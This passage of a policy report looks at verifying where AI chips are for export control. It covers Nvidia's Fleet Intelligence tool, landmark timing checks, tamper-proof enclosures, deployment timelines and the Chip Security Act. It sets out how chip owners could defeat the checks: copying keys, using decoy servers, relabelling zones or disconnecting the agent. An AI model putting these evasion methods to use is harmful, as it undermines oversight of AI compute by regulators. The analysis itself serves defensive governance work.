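| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in hardware for checking | No |
| Video inspection | Inspectors view the hardware remotely | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's equipment | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | The chip's position comes from GPS signals | No |
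| Geolocation by network | The chip's position comes from the networks it connects to | No |
| Geolocation by timed replies | Landmarks measure the round trip | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. GPS, for example, is much more precise than timing, but AI Frontiers points out that an owner can fake the satellite signals and that the real ones often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

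CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two methods that passed would find per dollar. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections. Timing also scales better, because a landmark can check another thousand chips with little extra work, while an inspector has to visit them.

CSET describes the cost of a timing system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* was more optimistic, finding that software alone could provide delay-based checks in the near future, probably for less than $1 million. Either way, the system would cost little compared with the chips. The Singapore company's 10,000 chips would be worth $300 million at $30,000 each.

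Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a slightly indirect cable can cause an error of that size. Timing could still distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but it could not reliably show whether a chip was in Singapore or in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. It would also miss a move from the company's declared data centre to a secret one across town.

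CSET concludes that location checks would help enforce export controls by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks' serious shortcomings have received too little attention. A failed check cannot by itself prove smuggling, since a network fault could also cause one, so CSET proposes sending inspectors to investigate. Inspections would take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the export rules, as extremely constrained.

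CSET also recommends that one organisation track where every chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, because a chip could otherwise drop out of the records when it is resold. It suggests that this organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks, so that nobody with a stake in the result controls the measurements.

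Trials of the full method have been modest. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. This is good evidence that the method can work on chips already in use, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner does not test whether a smuggler could defeat it.

### What Nvidia's tool collects

The largest deployment is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service that helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. Nvidia built it to catch faults, find idle chips and keep an inventory, and only later presented it as a tool against smuggling.

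The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent reads the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and errors, and how busy the chip is. It also collects data about the server's CPU, memory, disks and network. The agent cannot change the server's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it sends.

Normally the agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the customer views them on a dashboard. It can also write them to a file on the server without contacting Nvidia. This might suit an operator with strict secrecy rules, but a remote verifier would receive no live evidence.

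The service checks the GPU's integrity once a day, or whenever the customer asks. NVIDIA does this with its ordinary attestation procedure, used here to keep an inventory of chips rather than to protect a customer's data.

The GPU signs only the evidence for this check. A dishonest owner could still make up the power or usage figures, as with any readings the owner's software reports.

The service also provides signed evidence only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but does not attest them, although the H100's hardware can produce attestation reports. If the Singapore company owned H100s, its inventory would depend on what the agent reported.

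### How the tool estimates location

Nvidia's documents contain less about location. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. A new machine has no zone until the customer assigns one by hand. According to the agent's command reference, the zone label is optional and the customer can overwrite or erase it. The label helps an honest operator find a broken server, but the Singapore company could give a server in Shenzhen the label "Singapore".

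While Nvidia was still developing the tool, Reuters reported that it also measured delay, by timing messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. This account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, put the tool's precision at roughly that of ordinary internet location services. Nvidia had not then formally confirmed that the software could locate a GPU.

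On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) again describes a method based on delay and readings from the servers.

The security of this method depends on whether the GPU's signature is part of the timed reply. Nvidia's launch announcement explains the signature but does not mention timing. The Reuters account refers to timing the customer's systems, which may mean the server rather than the GPU. If the two checks are separate, the customer could defeat them with the decoy server described above. If the signed reply must meet a deadline, the customer would need to steal a key or speed up the signing.

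The customer can turn the tool off by uninstalling the agent or blocking its connection, and the GPU will keep working. Nvidia first described the service as opt-in and customer-installed, and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. It now plans to require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. This would give Nvidia grounds to question a company whose servers stop reporting, but the company could still stop them from reporting.

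Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, ten times as many as the Singapore company has. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are installed in total or which models the tool covers. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of Nvidia's chips the tool covers, or how many of the covered GPUs can supply signed evidence.

These chips also mostly belong to customers who volunteered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The new owners of those chips have no reason to install the agent. The tool would help find smuggled chips only if someone knew which chips should be reporting and investigated those that weren't. Nvidia could compare the reports with its sales records, but it would then be using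 its own servers to police its own customers, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

### What dedicated hardware would add

US officials have already used separate hardware to locate chips. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes tracking devices that the authorities placed in the packaging of selected Dell and Super Micro server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. Such a tracker can follow a chip during shipping, when the chip is off. However, a smuggler who finds the tracker can remove it, and the method depends on secrecy, so it would not suit a permanent rule that every owner knows about.

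The purpose-built alternative is a small secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could do this job, or a simpler device could do nothing except answer landmarks. Either would use the same timing method as existing chips. The difference would be in how hard it was to cheat:

| What the owner tries | Timed check on an existing chip | Secure processor in an enclosure |
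|---|---|---|
| Copying the key | A server in Singapore can answer for a chip elsewhere | Breaking in should erase the key |
| Using a decoy server | Works if the system times the server and not the GPU | Fails if the secure processor signs the timed reply |
| Speeding up the signing | Could hide hundreds of kilometres | Gains little if the processor already signs very quickly |
| Moving only the AI chip | Fails unless the owner has copied its key | Fails if the enclosure or a cryptographic link keeps the two together |
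| Disconnecting the device | The chip keeps working | The chip keeps working unless it needs a usage licence |
| Renting the chip to a forbidden user | The check still passes | The check still passes |

A dedicated processor could also allow tighter limits. If it always answered within a hundredth of a millisecond, its delay would add only 1 km to the distance limit in fibre. Network delay would still add far more, so dedicated hardware would not by itself get around CSET's 20-mile limit. Landmarks inside the data centre could help, but the verifier would have to guard them from the owner.

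A usage licence on its own does not depend on where the chip is, so linking it to location would be more valuable. If the government renewed a licence only after a landmark had placed the chip in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen would stop working when its current licence ran out. A firmware update might provide a weaker version of this on existing chips, but an owner who stole a chip's key could pass the location check and keep getting licences for it.

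Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by measurable features of its hardware, which a thief could not copy along with its key. This would make a stolen key less useful without requiring an enclosure. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but telling a million chips apart would be much harder. The verifier would also have to make sure that the fingerprint came from the same place as the timed reply.

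Chips could also confirm one another's presence. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that do this regularly, so that an owner would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. If the Singapore company sent 1,000 of its chips away, the other 9,000 would report them missing. These checks would show only that the chips were together, so at least one chip would still need a landmark to show where the group was.

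An enclosure for this purpose would not have to withstand every attack. A smuggler seeking profit would gain nothing by spending $100,000 to open an enclosure around a $30,000 chip. A government that wanted the chips for a secret military project might pay, and could spread the cost of developing the attack over thousands of chips.

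## How soon each route could cover most AI chips

How soon a mechanism could cover most AI chips depends on how long it takes to develop and, if it needs new hardware, how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. Nvidia got its location tool onto more than 100,000 GPUs without changing the hardware, because operators only had to install a program. A secure processor in a sealed enclosure would take years to design, test and manufacture, and companies would keep installing chips without one during that time.

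### Four ways to add a mechanism

Governments could act fastest by using a feature that chips already have. The owner installs the required driver and restarts each chip in the required mode. The verifier needs a list of the chips, a service that checks their reports, and an agreement on which software to approve.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless estimated in 2024 that TEEs good enough to verify a treaty would take one to four years, and that locating chips by timing their replies would take two to four. They assume that a state with physical access to the chips will try to cheat. If the protections in current chips proved too weak, governments might have to wait for new chips. But the estimates are optimistic in assuming worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart describe the estimates as quick and have low confidence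 in most of them.

The estimate for location has been partly tested. In November 2026, two years after it was published, Nvidia presented its tool as a way to verify location. That is the early end of the estimated range, but an owner can switch the tool off, so it falls well short of what a treaty would need.

A firmware update takes more work because the chipmaker has to write, test and sign the new code, and owners have to install it. The chip must also reject older versions, or an owner could undo the update. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding usage licences this way would take one to three years. They think such licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, so they would also install security cameras, which requires access to the building.

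They estimate that an enclosed location processor, fitted beside existing chips, would take one to two years to develop and about another year to mass-produce and install. It would be much simpler than an AI chip, so it would not have to wait for a new chip generation. The estimate assumes that inspectors can find the chips and get temporary physical access to them. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for a complete flexHEG device, which would do much more.

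Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for flexHEG could be ready for data centres in one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work, if engineers adapted existing methods such as seals and cameras. They estimate that an open design for the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that a system for describing and checking the AI chip's operations would take about 24 more. Twenty engineers could in theory design the processor in two years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. That goal looks out of reach, because there is no complete device at the end of 2026.

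New circuits inside the AI chip would take longest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to get them into all the leading designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This period starts only when the chipmakers begin active work, and Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Ansari cites a slightly longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent.

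If work on each option began in January 2027, these estimates would give the following dates.

| Option | Estimated time | Ready at |
|---|---|---|
| Usage licences through a firmware update | 1 to 3 years | Start of 2028 to start of 2030 |
| TEEs good enough to verify a treaty | 1 to 4 years | Start of 2028 to start of 2031 |
| Location processor beside existing chips | 2 to 3 years | Start of 2029 to start of 2030 |
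| Complete flexHEG device | 2 to 5 years | Start of 2029 to start of 2032 |
| New circuits, until older chips no longer matter for the most advanced training | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

The ranges overlap, so a slow firmware project could finish after a fast retrofit.

### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

New chips soon account for most AI computing power, because companies buy far more of it each year than the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total ever sold grows at the same rate, then for every 100 units today there were 40 a year ago and 16 two years ago. Chips from the last year would then hold 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and those from the last two years 84%. The share from the last *n* years is 1 − 1/2.5^*n*, which passes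 one half at about nine months. Epoch AI also found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, close to the rate assumed here.

The next table applies the formula to a feature that every new AI chip has from January 2027, and to one that arrives in January 2030. It also shows the results if sales stayed level from January 2027.

| Start of | 2027 feature, sales keep growing | 2030 feature, sales keep growing | 2027 feature, level sales | 2030 feature, level sales |
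|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 2029 | 84% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 2030 | 94% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 2031 | 97% | 60% | 79% | 20% |
| 2032 | 99% | 84% | 82% | 33% |
| 2033 | Over 99% | 94% | 85% | 42% |

A slowdown in chip sales would delay coverage much more for the later feature. If sales kept growing, the 2030 feature would cover most computing power within a year. If sales levelled off, it would still cover less than half after three years, because so many of the chips in use would date from before 2030.

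Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Petrie and Aarne are unsure that growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. The table also does not account for retired chips. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on the total while sales grow this fast, but they would matter more if sales levelled off.

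Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing older chips. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, new chips would provide 92% to 97% of it by then. A verifier who needed to cover only half could do so about nine months after every new chip had the feature. If chipmakers started work in January 2027, the verifier would reach half between late 2028 and late 2031.

In practice, a feature reaches new chips gradually, though Nvidia tends to change generations within a few quarters. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Blackwell chips supplied 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, and 77% in the next quarter. Other chipmakers would have to add the feature too. If only Nvidia did, and it kept 60% of the market, coverage would reach 36% after one year and 50% after two, and could never pass 60%.

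### The chips that would never have it

Even a small share of chips without the feature can provide a lot of computing power. By late 2025, the chips in Epoch AI's sales table had a combined peak speed equal to about 18 million H100s. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 45 million at the start of 2027. If every chip sold after that had the feature, the earlier chips would make up 6% of the total by 2030. But a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s, so the earlier chips could carry out about 1,400 such runs at once, and they would become more useful as algorithms improved. If the feature arrived in 2030 instead, the chips without it would equal about 700 million H100s.

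Suppose the Singapore company's 10,000 chips are H100s, and its purchases grow as fast as the market's. A year after the feature arrives, chips that have it would provide 60% of the company's computing power. Its old chips alone could still pass the EU's threshold in about a month.

Retrofitting could reduce this remainder, but factories would keep producing chips while inspectors worked. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold during the retrofitting year, the chips that existed at the start would hold only 40% of it by the end. Factories would therefore also have to fit the device to new chips. If they fitted it to all of them, and inspectors retrofitted half of the older chips by computing power, coverage would be 80%.

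A few owners hold most of the chips, which would help with both firmware updates and retrofitting. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If those five cooperated, a verifier could reach most existing chips without tracking down thousands of small owners, though smuggled chips would be among the last it reached.

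The companies training the most advanced models might also be covered sooner than the average chip owner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 75% of its capacity would have a new feature after one year and 94% after two.

### How much of the stock has confidential computing

Nvidia's confidential computing has a head start because the company has sold chips with the hardware for it since 2022. The Hopper and Blackwell generations make up about 61% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales table. Blackwell alone, which can encrypt the links between GPUs, makes up 35%.

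Most of the rest comes from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Some of those chips may have similar protections, but a verifier would have to learn to check each maker's version. Google's share may be growing. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPU chips Google shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Owners of chips that support confidential computing cannot always use it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version worked with Intel and AMD CPUs but not with Nvidia's own Grace CPU, which directs the GPUs in its GB200 racks. It also could not yet protect a job running across several servers. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the stock could use Nvidia's feature in late 2025.

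Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much of it has the feature switched on. The share is probably much smaller than 61%, because the feature is optional and slows training, and the *Beyond Training* survey found little sign that the big model providers use it.

Rubin's rack-wide protection is a real example of a feature arriving around 2027. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, but had recently started shipping them when Epoch AI reported in October. If every chip Nvidia sold from January 2027 were a Rubin in a protected rack, then by the earlier calculation the protection would be available on about half of all computing power by 2029. Owners might take longer to start using it. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, even though they make chips faster.

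### What AI forecasts mean for the choice

A government's choice of route should depend partly on when it expects to need strict limits on AI, and forecasters disagree about the timing by more than a decade.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, neither a retrofitted device nor new circuits would be ready in time, and even firmware licences would probably be late. Governments would have to use the attestation that chips already have, along with measures that need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think a chip registry and counts by inspectors could be in place within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre within two.

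In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later median date of 2040 for full automation. On that schedule, even the slowest estimate for new circuits would leave about five years to spare. Governments could then wait for hardware that rival states trust, rather than build a treaty around commercial features with known weaknesses.

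The retrofitted device would matter most if the need arose between about 2029 and 2032, when it could be ready but most chips might still lack the new circuits.

A long forecast is a weak reason to delay development, though. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. Petrie and Aarne point out that companies may still be using data centres built in the late 2020s for AI development after 2030, so if the hardware isn't ready when those data centres are built, they could lack it for years. Ansari adds that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be the case by the time the hardware is developed.

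Rapid progress in AI might shorten some of these schedules by speeding up design work, but factories would still have to make the devices and people would have to install them. That progress could also help attackers, so a device designed in 2027 might face stronger attacks in 2030 than its engineers had planned for. Scher and Thiergart warn that mechanisms able to resist highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build.

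A government that can't choose between the forecasts could start using existing attestation and fund dedicated hardware at the same time. Even by Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate, developing flexHEG would cost about a third as much as the Singapore company's 10,000 chips.

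## What chipmakers and AI companies are willing to adopt

Estimates of how soon a mechanism could be ready assume that chipmakers will build it and owners will use it. Companies have adopted confidential computing for serving AI models because their customers want privacy, with little pressure from governments. They have been slower to accept location checks, and Nvidia's announcement that it would require them came only after the US government had tightened its export rules.

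### Who sells private AI

Gloria Z's main examples of private AI services came from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil. In June 2026, an Apple executive said the company was extending Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud (新浪网, *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云*, 2026). Chawake had already named the B200 as the likely chip (*Apple's Gemini-powered Siri might run on Nvidia's encrypted chips*, 2026). It is one of the advanced GPUs that governments most want to monitor.

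More companies followed in the autumn. Google gave its private service a protected memory that works across a user's devices, as described in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). The Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its product for businesses. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, links the demand partly to public disputes over what customer data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had accessed and kept.

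OpenAI began testing a similar feature, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The *Beyond Training* survey had found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI, so the test is good evidence that developers of the most advanced models now see demand for it. The feature is still at an early stage, and OpenAI has not set a price.

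Customers can also get privacy without attestation. In September, Anthropic announced a scheme in which business customers store their data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), another Chinese news report. If many customers accept arrangements like this, a regulator will have fewer attested systems to build on.

### What outsiders can check, and whether they do

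The services differ in how much they let outsiders examine.

| Service | Stage in late 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil | In use | Attestations, with logs or source code open to audit |
| NEAR AI and Phala, two smaller providers | In use | Attestations and public source code |
| Cohere's Model Vault | In use | Cohere plans to publish its serving software |
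| OpenAI's Private Inference | Early testing | Attestations from the isolated hardware |

Publishing the evidence helps only if somebody examines it properly. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several recent failures at the smaller companies. The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. After the results came out, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. One of Phala's servers had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE.

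In early November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's trusted execution environment even though it was turned on. The program that served the models had administrative functions with no password, and a flaw in another program let the attacker reach them. The company teemoon had reviewed the public code and flagged the missing password in August, but it missed the other flaws used in the attack. At another company, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that would let an insider read the model's answers.

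These cases weaken the claim that commercial providers will do most of the security work for a regulator. Phala did lose business over its security problem. It had received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter and has received none since 11 November. But an outsider's experiment exposed the problem, not the customers' own checks. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, and of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers that software.

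The failures may be weak evidence about the largest companies, which can afford more testing. Phala, a Singapore company, handled only 0.16% to 0.3% of OpenRouter's 25 trillion daily tokens even before OpenRouter cut it off. Still, a foreign government that relied on Phala's attestations would have to budget for its own reviewers.

### Where customer demand stops

All the products above protect models in use, not models in training. A company that serves a finished model needs to reassure the customers who send it private data. A developer that trains its own model on its own chips already controls the machines and most of the secrets. It may still use confidential computing to guard the weights against thieves or the operator of a rented data centre. Because it might not announce this, public evidence cannot show how common the practice is.

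The cost would put some developers off. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of at least 10% when training on eight GPUs. A 10% slowdown across 10,000 chips would lose the Singapore company the work of 1,000 chips, which would cost about $30 million to replace.

Customers also buy privacy to keep others from seeing their data, and many would include regulators among those others. The other half of OpenAI's privacy package comes closest to a product that serves both customers and regulators. According to 凤凰网, it automates safety reviews so that OpenAI's staff can complete them without seeing what the customer wrote. This resembles Gloria Z's idea of attested software that passes every prompt through a safety filter, and a regulator could ask for proof that the filter had run.

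But a business that buys this service, like the hospital, has no reason to pay for proof about anyone else's jobs. Anthropic's scheme gives a regulator even less information, because its automated monitoring sends any warnings straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to look at them.

### The dispute over feasibility

The main dispute over location checks has been whether they would work. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act made a similar argument when they introduced the bill in May 2025.

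The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, accepted in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that companies had valid commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but opposed requiring them to. He wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff instead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 later that month.

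In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do what the bill would require (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so this is an interested party's account of a private conversation, but other evidence makes it plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as saying that a software version was "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia had also built such software before the association wrote its letter. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes private demonstrations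 of an optional update that used the confidential computing features of Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia and the association may have been answering different questions. Estimating a chip's location is feasible when its owner installs the software and keeps it connected. A legal requirement would also have to work on other companies' chips, in data centres with no internet connection, and against owners who want to cheat. The association could fairly call the technology untested under those conditions. "Potentially infeasible" was harder to justify, because the association's best-known member already had a working tool and the bill would have accepted on-site inspections instead.

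### How Nvidia came to require its own tool

Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional service. By early November 2026, the company had reportedly begun to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

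The timing suggests that political pressure had more to do with this than customer demand. Earlier that month, BIS had introduced the new export licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week about China's access to the company's chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, such as the bill Foster plans to introduce in the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

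Nvidia's announcement counts against Gloria Z's view that governments cannot realistically compel AI companies to make themselves auditable, at least on a short timescale. No law yet required the tool, but the threat of lost exports seems to have been enough to persuade Nvidia. Nvidia can in turn pressure its customers by refusing to sell them more chips.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The requirement covers the Singapore company but not American cloud companies, including any with data centres in Singapore, or businesses that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler could set up such a business as a front.

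Some sellers seem willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia's products in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new export rules were slowing business with honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that the company would happily adopt the tool if promising to do so helped those customers get approved. This is only one company, and the tool is free, but his answer suggests that companies will supply proof to a regulator that controls something they want.

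### Companies that would sell the tracking

Other companies want the government to require location checks because they might be paid to provide them. In June 2026, six companies, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They predicted that tracking would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" for American chipmakers. NBC News notes that the signatories would probably benefit from the requirements.

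GeoComply already checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video, the BBC and the betting company FanDuel. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published with the American Security Fund, a campaign group, compares chips to financial services, where the US Treasury recommends that companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. American authorities have fined institutions billions of dollars for serving such people. A similar duty for chip exporters would create a new market for GeoComply's products.

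GeoComply's explanation of timed replies is mostly sound, but the company says the secret key in an advanced chip is impossible to extract. The attacks on Intel's server CPUs give reason to doubt that.

The six companies' forecast about sales is harder to judge because it depends on whether officials would approve more exports in return for tracking and whether foreign customers would accept being tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicts that the requirements would damage trust in American chips abroad, and its members have far more money at stake than the tracking companies do.

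### What would make a chipmaker pay for new hardware

A chipmaker can release a monitoring program without changing its chips. It would need a much stronger reason to pay for a guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure or a protected meter.

The cost of developing the hardware is probably not the main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for developing flexHEG is $100 million, which spread over a million chips is $100 each, or about 0.3% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Making and running the hardware could cost more. Petrie and Aarne think that, without a strong reason, owners would accept a price increase of at most about 2%, or $600 per chip.

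Delay is a bigger risk than development cost. Suppose a chipmaker sells a million chips a quarter at $30,000 each. If the new circuits delayed a release by one week, they would postpone about $2.3 billion in sales, or 23 times the highest development estimate. A fault that shut down customers' chips could also do lasting damage to the chipmaker's reputation. A chipmaker might therefore prefer a separate device that another company could design and test, since problems with the device would not have to delay the chip.

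Access to export markets could justify the expense. Suppose the chipmaker makes a profit of $15,000 on each chip and fits the $600 hardware to all million chips. It would break even if the hardware led officials to approve sales of about 42,000 more chips, roughly four times the Singapore company's order. It would need fewer extra sales if it fitted the hardware only to exported chips.

But if officials would approve the same sales in return for a free monitoring program, the chipmaker would have no reason to pay for the hardware. Nvidia's decision to offer Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this. A government that wanted dedicated hardware would have to offer something extra, such as permission to sell more powerful chips or to sell to countries where the government did not trust software checks.

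Competition makes it risky for one company to act alone. If only Nvidia added the hardware, customers who disliked it could buy from AMD. A rule for all American exporters would solve that problem but would not bind Chinese suppliers. Flynn predicts that those suppliers would advertise their products as "tracking-free", but also accepts that American AI technology performs better, so customers who switched to Chinese products would give up some performance.

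Flynn objects especially to the part of the bill that mentions "workload verification methods", because buyers would dislike having their chips' tasks reported to the US government. Chipmakers may therefore resist meters and guarantee processors more than location checks, even at the same price.

Chipmakers might be more willing to adopt governance hardware if they could share the work of developing it or sell it as a feature. Gloria Z observes that security components shared by parties who distrust one another tend to become public goods, as encryption methods did. Chipmakers already need security circuits for their commercial customers, and a common open design would spread the cost. Usage licences could also let them disable stolen chips or charge customers by the hour. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining and Intel On Demand both helped their makers sell products. However, a chipmaker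 that built licensing for its own business would probably want to issue the licences itself, and a rival government would then have to trust that company.

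## Which route governments and foreign buyers would accept

Even if a mechanism works and chipmakers can afford it, a government has to require it and foreign buyers have to tolerate it. American politicians of both parties now want some check on exported AI chips. But the bill closest to becoming law would not require anyone to build new hardware, and China, the country American officials worry about most, is among the least likely to trust an American mechanism.

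### What the Chip Security Act would require

The first version of the House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, from May 2025, had two stages. In the first, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have location verification before anyone exported them or passed them on abroad. Exporters would use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. In practice, this limited the first stage to existing technology, since nobody could design and mass-produce a new security processor in six months.

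Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

In the second stage, Commerce would have a year to study what other features the chips should have. The bill listed protection against tampering, "workload verification methods", and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Commerce would have to estimate how much each method slowed the chips, whether it introduced new weaknesses, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat it on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne could not quantify that last cost for flexHEG's enclosure. Commerce would then have up to two more years to require the methods it judged appropriate.

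If this version had become law at the end of 2026, location checks would start by the end of June 2027 and the second-stage requirements by the end of 2029. Governments would use existing features first and could still demand dedicated hardware later.

A draft from July 2025 of the House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) loosened both stages. It gave Commerce a year to introduce the first requirement and let it accept any of several kinds of proof:

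- periodic on-site audits
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that establishes the location "with significant confidence".

The draft also stated that it did not direct Commerce to require location hardware. In the second stage, Commerce would offer incentives, such as faster export licensing, for better mechanisms, but another clause would require it to mandate any mechanisms it judged appropriate.

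The same draft partly addressed the fear that buyers would switch to untracked Chinese chips. Commerce would assess foreign competition every year and could extend American export rules to certain chips made abroad. If that failed and rival chips were common enough to undermine the law, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements.

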